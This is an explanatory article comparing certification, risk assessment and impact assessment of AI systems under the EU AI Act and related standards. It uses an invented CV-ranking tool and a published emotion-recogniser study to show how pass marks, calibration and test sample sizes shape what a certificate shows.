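# Certification, risk assessment and impact assessment of AI systems before release

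## Three kinds of assessment and the questions they answer

Certification, risk assessment and impact assessment are three procedures for examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system before people rely on it. The system may do one narrow job, such as looking for tumours in X-ray images or ranking job applications, or it may be a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots, which people use for anything from homework to programming. Some companies go through these procedures voluntarily, often because customers want proof. In other cases, the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes requirements on the makers of "high-risk" systems, and Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment when they automate administrative decisions.

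Both the provider and the deployer of an AI system take part in these assessments. *Article 3* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines the provider as the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer as the organisation that uses it in its own work. The provider knows how the system works and what data it learned from, but may know little about the people it affects. The deployer usually knows more about those people but little about the system or its training data.

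### What each assessor asks

A certifier asks whether a system meets requirements written beforehand. Certification is one kind of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation. In certification, a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user issues the statement that the requirements are met. When the maker issues that statement alone, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration"; a plainer name is self-certification. It is still self-certification if the maker brings in a consultant but controls the consultant's work.

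*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes conformity assessment as a sequence. Someone chooses the requirements. An assessor gathers evidence by testing the object, inspecting it or auditing records, and someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, a statement is issued to say so, and the assessor may return later to check that it still holds. Much depends on the choice of requirements. In the primer's example, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is of little use to a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot, however carefully the tester applies it.

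It is often unclear what certifiers should test in an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of a working group co-convened by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, criticises existing AI standards because they concentrate on how organisations make decisions and "lack clear direction on what to solve for", such as safety, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to choose the goal, since standards committees have no mandate to do so. Its criticism applies most strongly to management-system certificates, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, so a company can hold one and still sell a product that works badly.

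A risk assessor identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and then judges whether the risk is acceptable. There is no fixed list of requirements to work through, and an assessor who does use a list should not stop at the end of it. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The final judgement concerns the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

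Likelihood and severity are at least partly matters of fact, but acceptability is not. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that nobody can judge acceptability without also considering a system's benefits and what would be lost by not using it. A technology trade association with an obvious interest in this argument supported the paper, but the argument is sound up to a point, since people take risks for the sake of some gain. In hiring, however, the employer gets most of the gain while the applicant bears much of the risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods, treats "a risk to who?" as one of the most important questions in any such assessment, because a company may use "risk" to mean risk to its own finances and reputation.

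An impact assessor asks who the system will affect, how it will affect them, and under what conditions anyone should use it. The assessor considers good effects as well as bad ones. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the method consists largely of prompts, workshops, documents and discussions with developers and other stakeholders. ISO/IEC (2025) gives AI impact assessment its own standard, 42005, which covers effects on individuals, groups and society and is separate from the standard on managing AI risk.

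### One CV-ranking tool, three verdicts

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a common kind of recruitment software that compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives recruiters a score, a list of the top five candidates or a label such as "high fit". The Commission counts this software as high-risk even though recruiters may overrule it, because its ranking is the main input to the decision and could place candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities lower or exclude them. The following example uses an imaginary tool of this type, and all its numbers are invented.

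The tool's provider sells it for ranking applications for office jobs, and asks an independent body to certify it against a standard with three requirements. The top fifth of the ranking must contain at least 80% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider suitable. Suitable men and suitable women must reach the top fifth at rates no more than five percentage points apart. The tool must also keep a log of every ranking. The certifier runs it on 5,000 old applications, 500 of them from people whom recruiters had rated suitable. The top 1,000 places include 420 of the 500 (84%). The rates for suitable men and suitable women are less than three percentage points apart, and the logs are in order, so the tool passes.

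A risk assessor takes the same test data and looks for ways the tool might fail. It might, for example, rank people with long gaps in their CVs too low. Such gaps often come from illness, disability or years spent looking after someone. Of the 5,000 applications, 250 have a long gap, and 25 of those come from suitable people. The tool put only 10 of the 25 (40%) in its top fifth. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 60%, but even 60% is far below the tool's general rate of 84%. If an employer receives 10,000 applications a year in the same proportions, 50 suitable applicants will have a gap, and the tool will place about 30 of them below the line. At its general miss rate of 16%, it would miss only 8. The additional 22 people lose a chance of work each year and will probably never learn why. The assessor judges this unacceptable unless a recruiter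 reads every application with a gap, wherever the tool ranks it, and considers the residual risk tolerable with that safeguard.

So the tool fails as it stands but passes with a condition. The certifier made no mistake, because none of the three requirements mentioned gaps.

The impact assessment concerns one deployer, a chain of care homes that is the largest employer in its area and wants to use the tool to hire care assistants. The assessor talks to recruiters, staff and recent applicants. Two recruiters handle all 10,000 applications and have never had time to open any outside the top fifth, so the safeguard isn't applied in practice. Good care assistants often have short, informal CVs, and many are returning to paid work after years of caring for a relative, so gaps are much more common here than in the test data. Rejected applicants have few other employers nearby and no way to ask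 for a review. The assessor advises against using the tool as a filter. The chain could use it to decide which applications to read first, provided that recruiters read them all and applicants can ask for a review.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose an earlier version of the tool kept no logs, and a small law firm used it to sort sixty applications a year, all of which a partner then read. That version would fail certification, but an impact assessor at the firm would find almost nothing to worry about. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, such as the partner's reading.

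| | Certification | Risk assessment | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object assessed** | A product, process or organisation, within a stated scope | A system and the ways in which it could fail or people could misuse it | A system in a particular setting, with the people it affects |
| **Question** | Does it meet the stated requirements? | What could go wrong, how likely and how bad is it, and is that acceptable? | Who will feel the effects, how, and under what conditions should anyone use it? |
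| **Evidence** | Tests, inspections, audits of records | Failure scenarios, test results, incident records, expert estimates | Questionnaires, workshops, talks with affected people, facts about the setting |
| **Form of the verdict** | Pass or fail, with a certificate for a pass | A ranked list of risks and a judgement on the residual risk | A report or an impact level, with safeguards or advice not to proceed |
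| **Who signs** | An independent body (in self-certification, the maker) | Usually the provider, sometimes the deployer or an outside assessor | Often the deployer, sometimes the provider or an outside assessor |
| **What a wrong verdict looks like** | A certificate for a system that misses a requirement | A serious failure that nobody listed, or a likelihood set far too low | Harm to a group that nobody thought about, or a safeguard that staff never apply |

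### Built to specification and fit for use

Separately from the categories in the table, engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built to its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its use. The ranking tool passes verification if it gives the same CV the same score twice, writes its logs and clears the 80% threshold. Validation would check whether the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job. The certifier's test hardly did this, because it used recruiters' old ratings as a stand-in for ability. If those recruiters undervalued people who had been ill, a tool that copied them perfectly would meet its specification and still be a poor way to choose staff.

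"Verification" and "validation" also have other senses, and the differences matter when reading a certificate. ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that a claim about results already obtained is truthful, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, which is about as much as anyone can confirm before the use begins. In machine learning generally, and in the AI Act, validation data are the data developers use to evaluate and tune a model while they are building it, and the independent check before release uses separate "testing data". A provider who reports having validated a model may therefore mean only that its engineers tuned it.

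A system's fitness depends on what it is used for. EU law goes by the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, so an accuracy figure for office jobs does not directly apply to care work. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales talk all help to define the purpose. The European Commission adds, in the general part of its non-binding draft guidelines, that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. A general-purpose system that its provider presents as good for everything, with no consistent limits, also counts as intended for high-risk uses.

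Small differences in purpose can decide whether a system is high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, software that drafts a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. It is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself, or if it also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates. The Act has a separate category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could have predicted. An organisation that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. These rules will apply to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them by sixteen months.

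### Separate origins, loose labels

The three procedures developed in different fields. ISO/IEC traces its certification vocabulary to a handful of terms first compiled for traditional manufactured goods, whose units are similar enough that a tested sample can represent the batch. Risk assessment owes much to engineers working on machinery and control systems that can kill people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group points to safety-critical software, covered by the international standard IEC 61508, as a field with a long record of structured risk assessment. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, impact assessment has a history in finance, data protection and environmental studies. Its best-known predecessor is the environmental impact statement, which the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write before starting major projects. Such a statement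 covers one project in one place, whereas a product certificate covers every unit of a type, wherever it is used.

In practice people use the names loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no common vocabulary, with "risk", "impact" and even "audit" used for much the same activity. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* as "a mandatory risk assessment tool". It is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Its contents fit "impact assessment" better than "risk assessment", since officials must answer questions about effects on rights, health and economic interests, and about how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

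In the EU, these procedures are nested. A conformity assessment under the AI Act checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, one of which is that the provider run a risk management system. Ebers interprets this risk management system as including an impact assessment, because the provider must analyse foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Certain deployers, including public authorities, must also carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system.

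## How a product certificate is produced

Under the AI Act, legislators write the requirements for a product certificate, and standards committees make them measurable. For most high-risk systems, the provider then assesses its own system against the requirements, and nobody issues a certificate.

### From legal wording to evidence

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data for training and testing, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before an examiner can check this, someone has to specify how to test that kind of system and which result is good enough.

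Harmonised standards are meant to do this. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but they have to show that it is adequate. Where standards are missing or too weak, the Commission can write "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

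The evidence goes into the technical documentation, a file that describes the system, its intended purpose, development and data, the tests and their results, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider writes this file whichever route the system takes, so even an outside examiner starts from the provider's own account. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, advises providers in a non-binding guide to plan for the assessment from the first design phase, because much of the evidence has to be produced during development.

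### Internal control: three checks by the provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of the imaginary CV-ranking tool from the previous section would follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. This procedure consists of three checks and does not require an independent certifier.

The first concerns the quality management system, meaning the written policies and procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. The provider confirms that its system has all thirteen elements listed in Article 17 of the Act, including procedures for testing, handling data and reporting serious incidents.

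Next, the provider reviews the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets each requirement. AESIA recommends using whatever method suits the requirement, from reading documents to running new trials, and recording each evaluation. Annex VI only requires the provider to examine the information in the file, so a provider satisfied with its earlier tests need not run more.

In the last check, the provider verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. AESIA says that qualified staff who know the system should do this. Annex VI does not require them to be different people from those who built it.

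After that, according to AESIA, the system counts as having passed. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and lifts. This is self-certification, so the product can go on sale without anyone outside the company having seen the file. The national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on the market, can ask for it later. The provider of the CV-ranking tool would decide for itself whether finding 84% of suitable applicants is an appropriate level of accuracy, and whether to look separately at people with long career gaps. A detailed standard could reduce that freedom.

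### What a notified body reads, tests and demands

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. The provider normally chooses the body and applies to it for both examinations. The provider must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

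To assess the quality management system, the notified body reads the documents on all the elements in Article 17, the provider's description of how it keeps the quality system effective, the list of AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation of each. The notified body must give reasons for its decision. If the provider later wants to change the quality system or add a product to the list, it has to tell the notified body, which decides whether its approval still stands.

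The notified body's powers over the product itself increase in steps:

1. It reads the technical documentation. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection.
2. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own.
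3. It can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. It has to give reasons, and must first have exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

The second step matters most to someone reading a certificate. A notified body has to test the system only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, so it could lawfully approve a system it has never run. The certificate's full name, "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", reflects this. The certificate records that an examiner studied the system's documentation, and sometimes the system itself, and concluded that the requirements were met. It also identifies the system and states any conditions on the certificate's validity.

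A refusal must come with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. According to AESIA, a rejected provider may appeal, but may not reapply without changing the system or its documentation. No record exists yet of how long such an examination takes for AI. For medical devices in Spain, AESIA says it takes six to twelve months on average, approaching eighteen under the current device rules.

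Article 44 of the Act limits a certificate to four years for the uses listed in the Act and five for AI in regulated products. The provider can have it renewed after a reassessment, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired. The notified body also audits the provider's quality management system periodically, which does not happen under internal control. It can enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and can retest certified systems during an audit. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

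### Which systems take which route

The route depends mainly on why the Act treats a system as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, and Annex I lists product laws.

| System | Who examines it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
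| Biometric systems in all other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |
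| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Examiners under the laws of those sectors | For machinery, by 2 August 2028; no common date for the rest |

Providers therefore assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including systems that help decide who gets a job, a welfare benefit or asylum. The Commission can transfer the assessment of these systems to notified bodies. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The second consideration suggests that a shortage of examiners is part of the reason for relying on providers.

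The biometric group covers systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their bodily features, or infer their emotions. AESIA's example is a system that records attendance at work by recognising employees. The group does not include scanners that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

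A biometric provider may choose internal control only if it has applied standards that cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The only harmonised standard now available covers quality management, a separate obligation under Article 17, so every biometric provider would need a notified body if the high-risk rules applied today. More standards will probably appear before December 2027, and providers that apply them fully could then certify even emotion-recognition systems themselves.

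### Products that already have their own laws

If a product already needs an assessment under another product law, such as the law on lifts, the AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment rather than requiring a second one. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures that these product laws allow for each type of product. Most of the laws use procedures from a common EU set of eight modules, lettered A to H, some of which have variants. Under module A, the manufacturer checks everything itself. Under module B, a notified body examines the design, and under module C, which always accompanies B, the manufacturer makes sure that production matches the approved design. Under module H, a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, and the variant H1 adds an examination of the design.

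Module H1 is the closest match to Annex VII of the AI Act, but Jacobs and colleagues found it in very few product laws, such as those on lifts and cableways. Many products can instead use modules, such as B, C, F and G, that don't include an audit of the quality management system. An imaginary ride-on toy car, for example, might have a camera and an AI system that brakes before the car hits something. If the manufacturer hasn't followed the harmonised toy standards, its only route is module B with module C. A notified body would examine the car and the documentation and tests of the braking system. Under the Act as it stood when Jacobs and colleagues were writing, no outside body had to ask how the manufacturer would learn of braking failures after sale or what it would do about them.

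They consider this a serious omission because a single inspection is inconclusive if a system goes on learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. The examiner also needs to know how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. The argument is strongest for systems that learn while in use. A fixed braking model will behave the same way next year if it meets the same obstacles, so a well-chosen test keeps much of its value. But no test includes every obstacle, and an audit can at least establish whether the manufacturer has a way to find out about those the test missed.

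Jacobs and colleagues also describe a gap in the high-risk class. An AI safety component belongs to that class only if the law on its host product requires a third-party assessment. The legislators who wrote most of these laws weren't thinking about AI, and a product that was harmless enough for self-certification may become more dangerous once software controls it. If the law doesn't require a third-party assessment, the component is exempt from all the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

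Sometimes this happens even when product law treats the product as dangerous. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is in the highest class of medical device, class III, if a wrong decision could kill the patient. Yet when such software is custom-made and not part of an implant, EU law does not require a notified body to assess it, so an AI safety component in it is not high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this, and call for an urgent correction.

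A third problem is how to interpret the definition of high-risk. If the toy car did follow all the harmonised toy standards, it would not need a notified body, and on a literal reading its AI system would no longer be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 sets conditions for high-risk products whose manufacturers avoid a notified body in this way, and those conditions would be pointless if such products were not high-risk.

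All four authors work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises the organisations that perform outside assessments. They write in their own name, but their jobs may incline them to think well of such assessments. This possible bias is less of a concern for their mapping than for their recommendations, since anyone can compare the mapping with the laws. The article's date is a bigger limitation. The journal accepted it in March 2026, so it discusses the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, only as a proposal. The amendment became law in July.

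The proposal added an audit of quality management to the product routes, but removed the rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would only reverse the gap, since some products could then pass on an audit alone. The adopted text keeps those rules and adds the audit, followed by periodic surveillance, which closes most of the original gap. It is less clear how the audit works when a manufacturer lawfully assesses its own product, because the auditing rules are written for audits by a notified body.

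On the toy standards, the amendment supports the paper's interpretation. A high-risk product can still go through self-assessment, provided its manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendment leaves open the gap for products that need no outside check, and it slightly narrows the high-risk class. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product also does not count as high-risk merely because it needs an outside check for radio interference.

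This arrangement no longer covers machinery. Jacobs and colleagues had praised the EU's machinery law for requiring a notified body wherever self-evolving AI performs a safety function, which indirectly put such systems in the high-risk class. The Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law itself.

### What a management-system certificate leaves untested

The certificates that companies advertise for their AI are often for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply for this certificate. Auditors check whether the organisation has an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and impacts, internal audits and regular reviews by management. They interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate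 usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

This resembles the quality-management half of Annex VII without the product half. An auditor can confirm that a company sets accuracy targets and records its results, but does not run the model or decide whether the targets are high enough for the people the system will affect. At the company behind the imaginary CV-ranking tool, the auditor might find a sound procedure for choosing test groups and the minutes of a meeting that approved the results. The auditor could not tell from either document how often the tool ranked suitable applicants with career gaps too low, unless the company had tested for this itself. The certificate may cover only one department or service, so readers also need to check the scope printed on it.

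Certifiers also work to separate standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a body accredited only for management systems lacks the competence to assess a technical system. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends the product standard for Annex VII, because the procedure includes a review of the technical documentation as well as an audit.

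ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate for it creates no presumption that the holder complies with the law. Europe has written its own standard for that purpose, EN 18286, which describes how AI providers in any sector can set up and maintain a quality management system for the Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It is more useful legally than ISO/IEC 42001, but it too concerns the organisation. A provider could follow it fully and still have no accepted method for deciding whether its system is accurate enough.

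### The position in December 2026

Nobody yet needs a certificate under the AI Act. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessment.

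Most of the standards are still missing. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. So far, only EN 18286 has become a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest, including those that would help an examiner judge the product, are still in development.

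It is also unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated for AI. The codes that define what each body may examine date only from July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus added them. They are organised by product law, type of biometric system and technology, and one code includes AI agents. Notified bodies that already work under a product law can assess AI in those products for the time being, if authorities have checked their independence and competence. The official text on EUR-Lex requires them to apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin.

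Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to designate the bodies and for the bodies to examine the products. Team-NB has an interest in giving this warning, because its members would benefit from easier designation. But the warning is consistent with the eighteen months that AESIA reports for assessing ordinary medical devices. If an AI assessment took as long, a manufacturer would have to apply by February 2027 to finish in time.

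Many systems will not need an assessment even then. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without a conformity assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A company that launches its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without an assessment under the Act, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to complete all three checks of Annex VI.

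### Who pays the examiner

The provider pays the notified body and, in most cases, chooses it. Jacobs and colleagues mention, without pursuing the point, that legal scholars have criticised this arrangement. The worry is that a notified body with a reputation for refusing certificates will lose customers to a more lenient one. Internal control has a worse conflict of interest, because the provider's own employees do the assessment. The objection is therefore hardly an argument for letting providers assess more systems themselves.

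EU law tries to limit the damage from commercial pressure in several ways. Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and forbids them to do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks that an organisation has competent staff and works impartially and consistently, then continues to monitor it. Each member state has only one accreditation body, which is non-profit and has public authority. The organisations it supervises cannot threaten to switch to a competitor, so commercial pressure is much weaker at this level. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence, but not the only one.

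But accreditation concerns the examiner's general fitness, and the accreditor does not recheck each decision. Serious failures can go undetected in individual cases, as they did with the breast implants made by the French company PIP. TÜV Rheinland, a designated notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises while the company was filling implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the device law of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices themselves. They had to act only if there were signs that something was wrong.

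Payment may have had little to do with that failure, since a publicly paid examiner who announced visits and read only the paperwork could also have missed the silicone. Current EU law on medical devices includes unannounced audits. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require any to be unannounced, and it lets the notified body decide whether to retest during an audit. Accreditation cannot make up for this, because an accreditor checks whether a notified body does its prescribed work properly, and that work need not include unannounced audits or retesting.

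Under the Digital Omnibus, providers of a few high-risk systems pay for an outside assessment but do not choose the assessor. This applies when a system needs an outside assessment and is either built on the provider's own general-purpose model or run inside a very large online platform. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The notified body then has less reason to please the provider, who cannot take the next system elsewhere. In practice, this will mostly affect biometric systems, because the other listed uses need no outside assessment and AI in regulated products is largely excluded from the arrangement.

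## What test results can show about error rates

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and until detailed standards exist, most providers will decide for themselves what is appropriate. How much a passing result shows therefore depends on who chose the level, what the test measured and how many cases it included.

### An emotion recogniser that its developers certified

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) certified an emotion recogniser they rebuilt themselves, and published enough figures for outsiders to examine their conclusion. The recogniser is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a viewer stands in front of a film about a riot. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

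Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, had already tried to certify the original software, using a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The questionnaire covers a system's documentation but does not directly cover its code. Based on that assessment, the software's reliability looked certifiable if someone improved its testing and documentation, but its fairness did not, because nobody had defined which groups to compare. The original developers had moved on and could not fix anything, so the researchers rebuilt the software and ran it for the second attempt.

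The rebuilt version classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, about twice what guessing among four emotions would achieve. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, the scores add up to 100%, and the highest score is its confidence in its answer. Running the rebuilt version showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, a figure missing from the old documentation.

The researchers also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread. For four scores p₁ to p₄, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₄ ln p₄). It is zero when one answer gets 100% and highest, at ln 4 (about 1.386), when each answer gets 25%. The old model's entropy was 1.38, so it scored all four emotions almost equally, which could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

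Autischer and colleagues conclude that such a model is not dependable, which may be too harsh. Its training compared only the proportions among the four raw scores with the right answer and ignored the size of the scores. The percentages may therefore be low partly because of how the researchers converted the raw scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten before a standard conversion would raise the confidence without changing any answer. It is also uncertain how closely the copy resembles the original. The original network has 15,640 parameters according to the 2025 paper, while the copy has about 1,700 according to the 2026 paper.

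The researchers then built a larger network with over 300,000 parameters, added a third collection of photographs and labelled every face by gender, race and age group. The new model's test accuracy was 68.19%, its confidence 78.7% and its entropy 0.53. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable because the second set of images had a different composition, with only half as many calm faces. The researchers declared that the new model met the questionnaire's requirements for reliability and fairness, the only two of the six dimensions they examined. Their verdict has no standing in EU law, which will require a notified body to assess an emotion recogniser unless its provider can apply harmonised standards, which do not yet exist.

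### Who set the pass mark

The new model passed on reliability because 68.19% is above the minimum of 60%. Autischer and colleagues give no source or reason for that minimum, and the questionnaire leaves assessors to set their own targets and justify them for the application. Here the assessors were also the developers, and they reported the minimum alongside the result. They could have defended a minimum of 70% just as easily, and the model would have failed, though nothing suggests that they chose 60% to get the verdict they wanted.

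Two results fell below even this minimum. Accuracy was 54.89% on blurred images and 45.61% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted the first because whoever runs the installation can control the picture quality, which is reasonable for a fixed camera. They set the second aside because they could not find more training images of old people, and because old people are not the installation's main audience. The lack of images explains the low accuracy but does not make it acceptable, and people in this age group may still visit the exhibition. The researchers add that the problem would have to be solved before the model was put to other uses, but they still report that demographic gaps are acceptable in all the categories they tested.

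They also call the largest gap between racial groups acceptable, again without stating a limit. The gap is 7.85 percentage points, between nearly 70% for white people and 62% for African-Americans.

The 45.61% accuracy for older people probably comes from a small sample. The smallest group that gives this figure is 57 images, with 26 correct. If the sample was that size, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about a third and just under 60%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the shortfall.

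*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of TÜV Austria, which sells certification for AI systems. Developers write down minimum performance requirements before or early in development, based on the system's business purpose and any legal duties, then adjust the numbers after a risk analysis. They must also describe where the system will operate and how to draw a random sample of cases from there, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the test. They should not be able to inspect the test data in any way.

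This makes it much harder to adjust the pass mark to suit the result, but the developers still have a lot of influence. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the required statistical certainty should depend on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. For an emotion recogniser or a CV-ranking tool, other people bear most of that risk.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. By this measure, the old emotion recogniser was underconfident by about 27 percentage points, while the new one appears to be overconfident by 10.5. Someone who sees a confidence of 79% will expect roughly one error in five answers, but the new model makes nearly one in three.

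Autischer and colleagues count the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. The gap between confidence and accuracy did shrink, but the system went from being underconfident, which wastes people's time on unnecessary checks, to being overconfident, which gives them a reason not to check.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band. It cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one band cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The new model's error is therefore at least 10.5 points if the 78.7% is an average over all the test images. The researchers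 do not say whether it is, and they do not report a calibration error, although the questionnaire suggests this measure.

The 78.7% is almost identical to the model's 78.75% accuracy on its training images. This may be a coincidence, but it fits a common pattern. During training, a network's confidence adjusts to its accuracy on the training images. If its accuracy then drops on new faces but its confidence does not, it is overconfident. Developers can often correct this by using a separate set of images to rescale the confidence scores, which does not change the model's answers.

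Calibration can also differ between groups. If the model's confidence is also about 79% for people over 70, it overstates its accuracy for them by 33 points. A rule such as "ask a human when confidence is below 70%" would then do little for this group, which most needs human review.

### How many tests a claim needs

Even when the pass mark is set honestly and the measure is suitable, a system can pass by chance. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of its test cases right. With 200 cases, this is good evidence that it meets the requirement, because a classifier that was only 90% accurate would score at least 94% about 3% of the time. With 100 cases, it would do so nearly 12% of the time. That is above the usual limit of 5%, so the same score is not enough to show that the classifier meets the requirement.

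For the emotion recogniser, about a hundred independent test images would be enough to show that a model with 68.19% accuracy exceeds 60%. The recogniser's certificate is weak because of the 60% threshold and the exceptions, so more testing would not have strengthened it.

For systems that rarely fail, the number of tests becomes the main obstacle. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and each test is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet in use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n tests go well, p could still be above zero, but a large p would make such a clean run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

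(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

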